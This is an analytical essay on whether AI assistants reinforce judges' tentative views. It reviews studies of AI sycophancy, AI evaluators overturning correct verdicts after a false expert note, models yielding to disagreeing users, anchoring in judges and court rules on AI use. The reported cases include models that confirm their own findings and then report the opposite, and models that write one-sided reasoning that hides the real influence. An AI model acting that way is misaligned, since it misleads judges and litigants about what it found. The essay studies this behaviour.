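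When a model followed the suggestion, its reasoning could make the answer look independent. The researchers examined the written reasoning of the three small open models, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. On questions with a definite answer, the most common flaw was an abrupt switch to the suggested answer after reasoning that supported a different answer or none. A careful reader would catch this. On questions of judgment, the most common flaw was listing the advantages of the suggested option and ignoring its drawbacks.

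The second flaw is more worrying for a judge because checking the citations won't expose it. The style was also little help in detecting it, since sentence length, vocabulary and tone were almost the same whether or not the prompt contained a suggestion. A judge can notice what is missing only by already knowing the losing side's argument.

### Newer models and a false verdict

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested more recent models as evaluators in autumn 2026. It counted how many verdicts changed when an irrelevant cue was present, beyond what chance would produce. Across twelve tests, the median 2026 language model changed 9.7 verdicts in every 100, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, from 2024, and 14.0 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

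Whether newer models did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo depended on the cue. When given a bandwagon cue, which appeals to what most people supposedly think, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 15 verdicts in 100, Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed 6 and GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1. In one of the tests that used an authority cue, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 13, Sonnet 5.5 changed 14 and GPT-6.1 Sol changed 32. A judge's stated leaning is arguably more like an authority cue than a bandwagon cue, but these were not legal cases, and none of these cues was the user's own opinion.

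In a November study, *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems that judge whether another AI agent has completed a task. The tasks involved software, databases and web searches, not courts. The evaluators could check the facts by running code, opening files and querying databases. Each one judged a piece of work three times without any hint, then three more times after reading a note that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

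The false note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts an evaluator had originally got right. In one case an evaluator queried a database, confirmed that all 200 rows had been copied, and still failed the work. Even a note whose writer admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude evaluators, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, investigated, reached the right conclusion in their own words, and then deferred to the note. In the traffic-stop case, an assistant making the same error would watch the video, note that the driver never agreed to wait, and then report that he did because an expert had said so. A judge who sees that an assistant opened the exhibit therefore can't assume that it based its answer on the exhibit.

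The Claude evaluators also reversed themselves more often when they took more steps, but the correlation was weak. It doesn't show that checking made them worse, because harder tasks probably need more steps and leave more doubt.

Telling the evaluator that a fault existed had far more effect than asking it to check for one. Notes attributed to an expert had the most effect, and notes attributed to an earlier AI evaluator had the least. Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful reversals, but they also made the evaluators ignore notes that would have corrected a mistake. This is a difficult problem because an expert's opinion normally deserves some weight, and the evaluator had no way to tell that this one was arbitrary. But it should not have followed the note over a row count it had just made itself.

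Brown and colleagues suspect that the effect is smaller where the evaluator can verify the result directly, by running tests, for example, but they did not measure this. If they are right, the effect could be larger for legal questions than for database questions, since no test can settle whether a driver's nervousness justified a search. A tentative ruling in the file could have much the same effect as the expert's note, but nobody has yet run this experiment with one.

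### Models that decide without being told a view

When left to decide alone, some models follow the law more strictly than judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal came from a real war-crimes prosecution of a general accused of aiding atrocities in Bosnia. The earlier experimenters had varied whether the precedent in the file supported the conviction and whether the defendant was a remorseful peacemaker or a man who mocked the tribunal.

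GPT-4o mostly followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, while the judges did roughly the reverse. When the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while about 40% of the judges upheld it. Law students in another experiment had decided much as GPT-4o did.

None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. A judge's written reasons, like a model's, can therefore be one-sided and leave out what influenced the decision.

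The comparison has weaknesses. The whole file did not fit into one request, so GPT-4o worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. The precedent was only persuasive, so a judge could lawfully depart from it. When the precedent favoured reversal, GPT-4o upheld convictions somewhat more often than the students did. Posner and Saran suggest that it may be biased towards affirming, although the difference could be due to chance. If the bias is real, the model may have been following the trial court's view after all.

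*Silicon Formalism* (2026), by the same two researchers, used a newer model and a more ordinary case. A driver had badly injured his passenger, and the court had valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the only question was which state's law applied. In half the versions, a Wyoming court had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, a South Dakota court had to use the law of whichever state had the closest connection to the dispute, which the experimenters took to be the one where both people lived.

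GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same case in an earlier experiment did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and only some older models did worse than the judges. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party. However, the judges seem to have disliked the cap, since only 31% applied it, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases.

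The judges may have been less careless than the 52% figure suggests. South Dakota's test leaves room for discretion, and Posner and Saran doubt that it always requires the law of the couple's home state. The judges also had only 50 minutes, and in two of the eight versions of the case, every judge got the answer right. GPT-5's 200 runs on eight versions of one dispute show that it is consistent on that dispute, but they don't show that it would be right in 200 different cases. GPT-5 is no longer a current model, but there is little reason to expect its successors to do worse on such a question.

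These results support using a model as an independent reader of the briefs. They don't show how it would respond to a judge who had stated her view, because neither experiment included such a judge. Researchers could easily test this by rerunning all eight versions of the accident case with a sentence saying that the judge is inclined to apply Nebraska law, then again with Kansas in place of Nebraska. If GPT-5 still scored 100%, that would be good evidence that a clear rule protects it from sycophancy.

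### AI judges and AI advocates

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used cases without a clear answer. These were 15 appeals that had divided the judges, five each from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Models in 20 set-ups then acted as judge, each reading the facts and one argument from each side. The two arguments always came from different models.

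Depending on the AI judge, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if the quality of advocacy had made no difference. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

Some of this is desirable. The parties' right to be heard would be worthless if no argument could change the judge's mind, and in a close case the better argument ought to win more often. But the AI judges differed somewhat from the human experts on which arguments were better. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates' judgments are an unreliable benchmark, though, because the two agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs.

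Models that resisted good advocacy were not always judging independently either. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was among the models least affected by the advocates' quality, but it changed its decision 58% of the time when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, so its choices were often close to arbitrary. The steadiest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed 11% of its decisions. Order may also matter in other ways. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found that AI-simulated jurors tend to keep their early impressions as a criminal trial goes on.

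For a judge who chats with an assistant, the most useful part of the experiment left out one of the advocates. Each model first ruled on the case without arguments, then received an argument for the side it had ruled against, either in a new request or as a user's reply to its ruling. The table shows how often each model changed its ruling.

| AI judge | Argument in a fresh request | Argument as a user's reply |
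|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no extended reasoning | 29% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, longer reasoning | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning version | 74% | 46% |

The legal content was the same in both columns. The GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek figures are consistent with a model keeping to a decision it has already given, as a judge might keep to a written draft. The Claude models did the opposite and gave way far more often once a user was disagreeing with them. A judge who argues with an assistant's answer may therefore get her own view back, and the larger this effect is, the weaker the concession is as evidence that she is right. All of these models date from 2025 or early 2026, and the differences between them are a reason for a court to test a product before buying it.

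Suttle and Lillis conclude that giving a model both sides' arguments largely neutralises this kind of sycophancy, because the model no longer has a single user's position to agree with. That seems right when the model receives only two opposing briefs. If the judge adds her leaning to the request, the model again has a position to agree with, and Suttle and Lillis did not test that combination.

Using both briefs also leaves the parties dependent on the quality of their advocates. A tenant who writes her own brief could be at a disadvantage against a landlord with a good lawyer, even if the law favours her. She might be at just as much of a disadvantage before a human judge, but no human judges decided these 15 cases on the same arguments, so we can't compare the models with them.

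## Experiments on whether judges follow drafts or keep what agrees with them

A model that agrees with a judge's leaning does little harm if the judge ignores it, so the risk depends on how much the model influences judges. Psychologists were testing how judges respond to irrelevant suggestions long before such suggestions came from software.

### Numbers that judges had reason to ignore

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgment. The five included anchoring but not confirmation bias. To test anchoring, they asked the judges how much a plaintiff should receive in damages. Some of the judges first ruled on a request to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of suit in federal court. The researchers later called this request frivolous on the legal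 blog The Volokh Conspiracy, so the $75,000 figure gave the judges no useful information about the damages.

Buck (2008) reports that judges who had not ruled on the request awarded $1,249,000 on average, while those who had ruled on it awarded $882,000, or 29% less. The medians were closer, at $1 million and $882,000, so a few very large awards probably explain much of the gap between the averages. Buck argues that defendants gain from filing hopeless requests. The $75,000 figure seems to have lowered awards even though the judges had good reason to dismiss it, so a generated draft may also influence a judge who reads it and rejects its result.

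German researchers found a similar effect on prison sentences. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which trial judges with more than 15 years' experience on average all sentenced the same offender. A computer science student, playing the prosecutor, demanded either 12 or 34 months. The judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer, more than a third of the 22-month difference between the demands. The student's demand should have carried no weight, though a real prosecutor's might reasonably carry some.

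Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, used sentencing demands that were clearly uninformative. They told legal professionals in one study that the demand was random, and in another they had the participants throw dice to produce it. The demand still affected the sentences, and experience did not reduce the effect. According to InvestSMART's *Drop anchoring to improve returns*, an article for investors, the researchers had loaded the dice to show 3 or 9, and sentences averaged about five months after a 3 and eight months after a 9.

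In a further study in the same paper, participants who had considered a high demand found it easier to think of incriminating arguments than those who had considered a low one. Anchoring may therefore work partly by changing which arguments come to mind. A draft ruling could have a stronger effect, since it supplies the arguments as well as the result. But while a judge can shift a sentence by a few months without noticing, she has to switch from granting a motion to denying it, so anchoring might change the result only in close cases.

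Confirmation bias is harder to isolate in judges than anchoring. An experimenter must have a judge form a view, give her new material, and compare her with a judge who received the same material but started from the opposite view. Even then, the two judges may reasonably differ somewhat, because a person with good grounds for her view should be a little suspicious of evidence against it. The study of incriminating arguments comes close to such a test, but its participants started from an arbitrary number rather than their own conclusion.

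### Law students with summaries and highlighting

In the Harvard discussion paper *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024), Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues tested two kinds of AI assistance on 206 law students from nine American law schools. Each student read three complaints, the documents that open a civil lawsuit, and answered questions about them. The researchers randomly assigned students to receive a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, AI highlighting of its text, both, or neither. The highlighting was darker on words that had more influence on the summary. The tool came from Thomson Reuters, which employed two of the four researchers.

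Students without AI took about 22 minutes, and those with highlighting alone took just under 16, or 30% less. Summaries alone saved no time. Accuracy on factual questions was between 85% and 88% in every group. The students also rated how strongly they agreed that the plaintiff should win. Neither kind of assistance changed those ratings, shortened the students' written explanations, or made students less likely to scroll to the end of the complaint.

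This is good news about highlighting, but it is weaker evidence about influence than it seems. One of the summaries read, in part, "Defendant discriminated against Plaintiff on the basis of his race", which states an allegation as fact. Such a slanted sentence might be expected to raise students' ratings of the plaintiff's case, but students without the summary read the same allegation at greater length, because a complaint tells only the plaintiff's side. A better test would add the defendant's answer and give the students summaries that favoured one side or the other.

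The researchers also chose only from the 58 complaints, out of 100 considered, whose summaries two lawyers had both rated fit to publish, so the students never had to spot a bad summary. With about 50 students in each group, a comparison of two groups would reliably detect only differences larger than half a standard deviation, so the experiment could have missed a modest shift in opinion. The data date from early 2022, before ChatGPT. The tool also never proposed who should win.

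### Taking the advice that fits

When software proposes a result, people may follow it whatever it is (automation bias) or mainly when it fits what they already believe (selective adherence). Over many cases, both habits can produce the same rate of agreement, so to distinguish them an experiment has to vary whether the advice fits people's existing beliefs.

Two experiments tested whether people evaluating teachers follow the advice they are given or accept it selectively. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other evidence that contradicted it. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In the second experiment, however, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This happened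 with both human and algorithmic advice, which suggests that it was caused by the participants' beliefs rather than special trust in machines.

The same researchers later repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm, and did not find selective adherence. The scandal may have made officials more careful, which would mean that people can resist selective adherence when they are alert to it. The earlier result may also have been less robust than it looked.

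Green and Chen found a similar pattern in an experiment on predictions of reoffending, summarised in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). Participants followed the algorithm more when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

There is also evidence from real cases. Virginia introduced risk scores in 2002 to help judges keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison. According to Nielsen and colleagues, Stevenson and Doleac found that the scores affected sentences, but that judges were more lenient than the scores suggested towards young defendants and less lenient towards Black defendants. The overall incarceration rate did not fall.

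The leniency towards young offenders is not necessarily a bias, because a judge may accept that they are more likely to reoffend and still think their youth makes them less blameworthy. The departures by race are much harder to defend this way. Either way, these judges used the scores selectively, which would not have been clear from a count of how often they agreed with the advice.

### Whether the advice comes before or after a first view

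Agudo and colleagues also tested the order of consultation. In their first experiment, 150 members of the public in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed to the same verdict, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system, scripted by the researchers, also rated it as high or low, without giving reasons. Its rating was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

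One group rated each case alone before seeing the AI's rating, then chose whether to confirm or modify that rating. The other group did the same two steps in reverse order. The table shows the results for the case where the AI was wrong. The last two rows come from combining the published counts.

| Answer when the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when judging without the AI's rating on screen | 66% | 37% |
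| Correct when confirming or modifying the AI's rating | 43% | 34% |
| Chose "medium" when confirming or modifying | 43% | 46% |
| Ended up with the AI's answer when confirming or modifying | 14% | 20% |

The first row strongly supports deciding first. People who had already seen the wrong rating were much less accurate on their own than people who hadn't, even though the rating was no longer in front of them. But the people who decided first lost most of their advantage once they saw the rating too. Their accuracy fell from 66% to 43%, and the remaining gap between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

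Few of them adopted the AI's answer. Most of those who got the case wrong at that step had chosen "medium", which looks like a compromise. A judge can't half-grant a motion to exclude evidence, so it is unclear how these people would have decided if forced to choose. The button marked "modify" may also have encouraged them to adjust the AI's rating instead of returning to their own. A judge who edits a generated draft faces the same temptation to adjust it instead of returning to their own view.

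When the AI was right, seeing its advice first seemed to help. Of the participants who did, 63% judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged first. But the second group made those judgments before seeing any advice, so the 35% doesn't show that deciding first kept them from benefiting from good advice later.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers judged nine cases, using a scale from 0 to 100 for their unaided judgments. The researchers removed the more ambiguous statements, and the AI was wrong in three of the cases. When the evidence pointed to innocence, people who judged first gave an average guilt rating of 18, while those who had already seen the wrong advice gave 28. When it pointed to guilt, those who judged first gave 80 and the others gave 71. But when participants confirmed or modified the AI's rating, about 30% of each group got all three of the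 cases with wrong advice right. The apparent benefit of seeing correct advice first did not recur.

Agudo and colleagues recommend that people judge first, the AI then offer a second opinion, and someone else resolve any disagreement. Their results only partly support this order, because deciding first protected the initial judgment but barely improved the one made after the advice. Deciding first worked better in another experiment the paper describes, by Green and Chen. Participants predicted whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested, and those who made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's made the most accurate final predictions.

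For judges, the more surprising finding is how easily people gave up a correct first view, since the usual worry is that a judge who has already decided won't change her mind. But these participants had no reputation at stake, had written no reasons, and spent only minutes on the case. Someone who has written six pages explaining why a traffic stop was lawful would probably hold her view more firmly, whether it was right or wrong.

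A pathology study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), offers a way to measure this. Participants first estimate the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample without help, then estimate it again with an AI prediction. To measure automation bias, the researchers count correct first estimates that became wrong after a wrong prediction. To measure anchoring, they calculate:

R = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

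Suppose a judge would award $500,000 in damages, an assistant suggests $900,000, and she settles on $600,000. R is 100,000 ÷ (300,000 + 100,000), or 0.25. It would be 0 if she ignored the suggestion and 1 if she adopted it. If she reacted against the suggestion and cut her award to $400,000, R would still be positive, at 0.17, so researchers would also have to check the direction of the change. This measure is useful for legal research because it doesn't require a known correct award. Counting overturned correct answers does require a known answer, which contested motions often lack.

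### A judge's own findings and an AI draft

One federal judge has compared an AI draft with a ruling he had already written. Rodriguez (2025), in *Judging AI*, describes a trial over two dozen provisions of a Texas election law, with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. He and his staff wrote the findings of fact and conclusions of law in the traditional way. These ran to 130 pages according to Bloomberg Government, or 140 according to an account quoted in eDiscovery Today's *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous* (2026).

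Rodriguez published his findings on the relevant claims before asking Merlin, a document-search tool that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the time, to write about one of them. The claim was that a restriction on paid canvassing in the presence of mail-in ballots violated free speech. He did not upload his own ruling, so the tool could not copy it.

Only two or three of the first result's 12 pages were relevant, and it discussed parties whom the court had already dismissed. Rodriguez then wrote a much longer prompt that asked only for findings of fact and listed the parties and topics to cover. This produced ten pages with specific, accurate examples, such as a group that had cancelled candidate forums and another that had stopped helping voters.

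The second prompt was clearer, but it also assumed more of the answer. In it, Rodriguez asked for examples of the "difficulties and confusion" that witnesses had experienced with the restriction, and for conclusions "showing how" it had limited the plaintiffs' speech. Someone writing a prompt for the state would have asked for evidence that the groups had carried on as before. Rodriguez acknowledges that he had to "bake some judgments and assumptions" into the prompt. His test shows that the tool could find evidence for a stated conclusion in a very large record, but not that it would have reached that conclusion itself.

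Rodriguez also noticed that the tool's agreement with him on one point deserved little weight. Both applied strict scrutiny, the demanding legal test that the plaintiffs wanted, but he suspects the tool did so only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs than the defendants. A judge who leaned the same way and didn't know this could easily have been reassured by the tool's agreement.

A smaller comparison shows how the choice of testimony can affect a summary. Rodriguez had an intern and Merlin each describe kerbside voting, in which election workers bring the ballot to a voter's car. The intern described waiting for an election worker and a process that could take 45 minutes. Merlin's summary described the service as available at every polling place and as secure as voting inside. The comparison was uneven because the intern had worked from one witness on one day, while Merlin drew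 on several. Still, a judge who read only the intern's summary would start with quite a different impression of the burden on voters from one who read only Merlin's.

The time saved is uncertain. Rodriguez estimated in Bloomberg Government that with these tools he could have issued a checked ruling in two months instead of ten, but the AI's ten pages covered only the facts of one claim. According to eDiscovery Today, the tool took minutes to produce a first draft that had taken his team weeks, but the result needed fact-checking, which the parties also have to wait for.

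Because the ruling was already public, the experiment could not show whether the draft would have influenced it. Rodriguez chose this order deliberately, which was right for the parties. He warns in the article that a judge may become anchored to an AI response or accept one because it matches her beliefs. His ruling was also not a neutral test of the tool's accuracy, because if the tool had been right about a fact that he got wrong, his comparison would have counted it as the tool's mistake.

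In the article, Rodriguez wrote that he did not and would not "currently" use generative AI to draft orders that he filed. Wu reported that by April 2026 he sometimes did so after deciding a case. In the election case, he had already decided the case and worked out his reasons in writing before the tool produced anything.

### Students, lay people and judges

The finding that AI summaries did not sway law students is only weak evidence about judges, because students followed precedent more closely than judges did in the earlier experiments with the war-crimes appeal that Posner and Saran reused. It is not obvious how judges would differ. A judge who feels free to depart from precedent may also feel free to reject a draft, or she may keep whatever parts of it support the result she wants.

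The case for generalising is better for anchoring, because anchoring affected experienced judges and experience did not reduce it. Agudo and colleagues also cite earlier research in which lay people and professionals behaved alike when using algorithmic advice.

In real cases, however, judges have to give reasons, and the losing side can usually appeal. The judges in the anchoring experiments only had to give a number, and it had no real consequences. Having to give reasons should protect against some bad influences, though less so when a drafting assistant writes them. Appeals are better at catching mistakes of law than shifts within the normal range of rulings. An appeal court might well have upheld both $882,000 and $1,249,000 for the same injury.

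Judges also use a tool for much longer than people in an experiment do. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that even trials in working courts can mislead for this reason. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave the one participating judge a risk score only in even-numbered cases, and preliminary results showed little effect on decisions. Raji and Liu suggest that a judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently may disregard a score that she sees only half the time.

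In the simplest version of Raji and Liu's model, a judge follows the scores once more than a certain share of her past cases have come with one. If that share is 60%, a trial that provides scores in half her cases will find no effect. When the court then introduces scores in every case, she will follow all of them. The threshold is an assumption, and real judges are unlikely to switch so abruptly. But the model is a good reason not to infer from a small pilot that drafts will have little influence once every motion comes with one. Raji and Liu also model the opposite possibility, that a judge trusts the tool less as she sees it make mistakes.

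High agreement in daily use is also hard to interpret. Agudo and colleagues cite figures showing that officials in Catalonia's prisons depart from a risk tool called RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, whereas only 17% of the participants in their first experiment went along with the wrong rating. But the RisCanvi figure covers all ratings, including correct ones that officials had no reason to change. Changing a rating also requires a second person's approval, so some officials may agree to avoid the extra work. Turning a ten-page draft denial into a grant would also take a judge a lot of work.

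### From a leaning to a ruling

An AI assistant reinforces a judge's mistaken first view only if her leaning affects her request, the request affects the draft, and the draft keeps her from changing her mind when she otherwise would have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hearings would normally lead judges to correct 50 mistaken leanings in 1,000 motions. If judges word their requests one-sidedly in half of those 50 cases, the software produces a draft favoring their leaning in 80% of that half, and a quarter of those drafts prevent the correction, then five of the 50 corrections are lost.

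That is one correction in ten, but only one motion in 200, so a court could easily miss it. The true figure might be lower than this multiplication suggests, because a judge who asks only for support may be unlikely to change her mind at a hearing anyway. Results from separate experiments on each step therefore can't simply be combined.

| Step | Closest evidence | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
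| Leaning to prompt | One-sided requests in the chat logs of Mehmood and colleagues; Rodriguez's second prompt | The logs do not record leanings, and Rodriguez is one judge who had already ruled |
| Prompt to draft | Tests of sycophancy in language models | Most measured short answers, not full draft rulings |
| Draft to the judge's view | Anchoring experiments with judges; order of consultation with lay people | The judges saw numbers and the lay people saw one-word ratings, without reasons |
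| View to final ruling | Appeal courts' counts of changed drafts; studies of risk scores | The drafts came from people, and the scores did not argue for a result |

The first step, whether a judge's leaning affects the request, would be the easiest to test properly. Researchers could give judges the same file, ask which way they lean, and then ask them to type the request they would send to an assistant. Lawyers who had not seen the judges' answers would try to guess each leaning from the request alone. If they guessed correctly much more than half the time, the leanings were affecting the requests. The test would take each judge about an hour and would not require an AI system.

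Recording leanings in real cases would be more informative but also more delicate. In *Invisible Judgments* (2026), Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, proposes software that stores a judge's first tentative view and shows it to the judge again later, as a check on whether the analysis merely followed instinct. She wants these records protected like a judge's notes. She also warns that a badly designed prompt of this kind could harden the first instinct instead of testing it, so courts should check its effect before relying on it.

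## What court rules require of judges who use AI

The main English and American rules on judges' use of AI contain nothing like the stored first view that Dominguez Braswell proposes. They are meant mostly to prevent fabricated citations, leaks of confidential information and judges letting software decide cases. A judge can obey almost all of them and still use an AI assistant only to collect support for the result she already favours.

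Suppose the judge in the traffic-stop case leans towards denying the motion. She opens a tool that her court has approved, uploads the briefs and types "Confirm that the stop was lawful." She looks up all six decisions cited in the answer and finds that they are real. She reads both briefs, watches the video, writes the denial herself and tells nobody about the query. It is hard to find a binding rule in these instruments that she has clearly broken.

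### The main instruments

England and Wales have two relevant documents. The first, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), covers judges and their staff. It lists summarising long texts as potentially useful, and legal research and legal analysis as "not recommended". Judges must check any information from an AI tool before relying on it and must "always read the underlying documents".

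The second, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dates from 9 October 2026 and mainly guides the senior judges and officials who choose the tools. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that it bars AI from deciding outcomes or replacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, adds that judges may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the UK and have web access switched off. Without web access, outside facts are less likely to enter a ruling. But a language model has general knowledge from its training, so a judge could still ask it how long solar panels last, as the Dutch judge did.

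The US federal courts sent interim guidance on AI to their judges and staff on 31 July 2025. They have not published it, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. The public knows its contents from a letter to Senator Grassley, in which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it as general suggestions. Under the guidance, judges should be wary of delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, take extreme care with novel legal questions and independently verify everything the AI produces. Because the guidance is unpublished, litigants can't easily complain that a judge ignored it. Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who leads the task force responsible for the guidance, said in September 2026 that more might follow within a year.

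California's rules on generative AI are stricter for court staff than for judges deciding cases. Under the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), Rule 10.430 required every court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025. The policy must cover anything staff do with AI, but it must cover judges' use only for tasks other than deciding cases. When judges use AI in deciding cases, Standard 10.80 applies instead, and it is advisory. A research attorney who generates a draft tentative ruling must therefore take reasonable steps to check it under a binding policy, while a judge who generates the same draft is only advised to do so. Court administrators are reluctant to regulate how judges reach decisions, usually because of judicial independence, but this leaves the person who decides the case with the weaker duty.

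Most of California's 58 trial courts have chosen to allow generative AI (Sawicki, 2026, *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules*).

New York's interim AI policy took effect in October 2025 and binds judges in all their work. Its text appears in the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025). Judges may use only approved products, must complete a training course first, and must thoroughly review the output. They must also ensure that AI tools are "never actually engaged in the decision-making tasks" that belong to a judge.

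Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* is a set of advisory guidelines adapted from Dixon and colleagues' *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), which was written for state and federal judges nationwide. Of all these texts, only the Texas guidelines and *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* are known to warn judges about anchoring and confirmation bias.

| Instrument | Tasks barred | Disclosure of a judge's use | Checking | Reinforcement of the judge's own view |
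|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, guidance and position statement | Determining outcomes; displacing reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion | No general duty to describe preparatory work | Verify all output; read the underlying documents | Not addressed in the guidance |
| US federal courts, interim guidance | None outright; caution against delegating core judicial functions | Consider whether, and to whom | Independently verify all output | Absent from the public summary |
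| California Rule 10.430 (staff, and judges' work outside cases) | None, though courts may add bans | Only for public works made entirely by AI | Reasonable steps | Not addressed |
| California Standard 10.80 (judges' work on cases; advisory) | None | Consider it for content given to the public | Reasonable steps, including for drafts by others | Not addressed |
| New York interim policy | Decision-making tasks | No duty | Thorough review | Not addressed |
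| Texas guidelines (advisory) | None listed | Where local rules require it | Verify all work product | Names anchoring and confirmation bias |

The judge in the example went against England's recommendation not to use AI for legal research and analysis. Under New York's rules, someone might argue that her query engaged the software in deciding the motion, but she could answer that she already had a view and only wanted it checked. Kerala's ban on using AI to arrive at a finding leaves the same gap. The Texas guidelines come closest to describing her mistake, but they don't bind her.

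### Advice that favours confirmation

The English guidance comes close to recommending her query. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary advises that AI tools are a poor way to find new information that a judge can't verify, and may be best seen as a source of "non-definitive confirmation". This is sensible protection against fabricated citations, but it has the same drawback as the early American adopters' habit of asking only questions whose general answer they already knew.

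"Non-definitive" is a useful qualification, since confirmation from a tool that tends to agree deserves little weight. The guidance doesn't explain how little, or mention that the tool is more likely to agree when a judge states a leaning in the question. It does warn that the quality of an answer depends on the prompt, but only as a matter of accuracy.

The English guidance also lists signs that a party's document may have been written by AI, including unfamiliar cases and arguments that don't fit the judge's "general understanding of the law in the area". A document from a tenant without a lawyer who has found a real but obscure precedent would show both. The guidance does not suggest rejecting the tenant's argument, and it sensibly advises judges to ask such litigants what checks they have made. But the list gives a judge who already leans towards the landlord an official reason to be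 suspicious of the argument most likely to change the judge's mind.

These texts also discuss bias at length, but rarely a judge's bias toward confirming a tentative ruling. The English guidance attributes bias to errors and prejudices in the training data and refers judges to the judiciary's handbook on equal treatment. The New York and California texts similarly focus on stereotypes and discrimination. Checking for these real dangers may lead a judge to remove an offensive sentence from a draft, but it won't show her that a neutral, accurate draft leaves out the driver's best precedent.

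The Texas guidelines are better, but they do not clearly separate anchoring from automation bias. They say that becoming "anchored" to an AI's answer is "sometimes called 'automation bias'", in which people trust the answer without validating it. Anchoring can also affect a judge who validates every sentence of a draft. The guidelines define confirmation bias accurately but require a judge only to "account for" it. The only concrete duty near that passage is to verify accuracy, which the judge in the traffic-stop example did.

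Some of the advice against AI also discourages requests that might test a judge's view. The English guidance does not recommend using AI for legal analysis, which includes asking for the strongest argument against a draft ruling, because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That assessment was harsh in October 2025 and is harder to defend now. GPT-5 applied the law correctly in every run of the Kansas and Nebraska damages case. An opposing argument can also be useful even if it is unreliable, because the judge can check it against the briefs. An unreliable confirmation is more dangerous because she has less reason to examine it closely.

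The English duty to read the underlying documents is probably the most useful rule for the losing side, because a judge who reads them may notice an argument that a summary omitted. Checking each sentence of the summary would not reveal the omission. New York's policy is less demanding and includes summarising among what may be AI's most valuable uses, because a summary can provide a basic understanding where reading everything "would have consumed an enormous amount of time". Staff must compare a summary with the original if colleagues will rely on it or the public will see it, but only the general duty of thorough review applies to a summary that a judge makes for her own preparation.

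The reading rule is also limited because it doesn't specify when judges must read the briefs, so a judge who reads them after asking AI to confirm a tentative ruling still complies.

Rules on approved tools could help with sycophancy, but the published criteria mostly concern security. New York's approval means that a product is "safe to use from a technological standpoint". The New York State Unified Court System's first list included the free version of ChatGPT and barred paid subscriptions. These criteria don't measure how readily a product gives way to its user. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, some models gave way to a disagreeing user far more often than others, so the choice of product could matter a great deal. England's steering group, which must assess the legal and ethical issues of each new tool, could test for this simply by submitting the same questions with opposite leanings.

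### "The judge remains responsible"

Nearly every instrument holds judges responsible for the work they produce with AI. English judges are "personally responsible" for material produced in their name and, according to the position statement, "fully accountable" for it. Federal judges are accountable for all work done with AI's help. In New York, users are accountable for their final work product, and in Texas, judges are "solely responsible" for their decisions.

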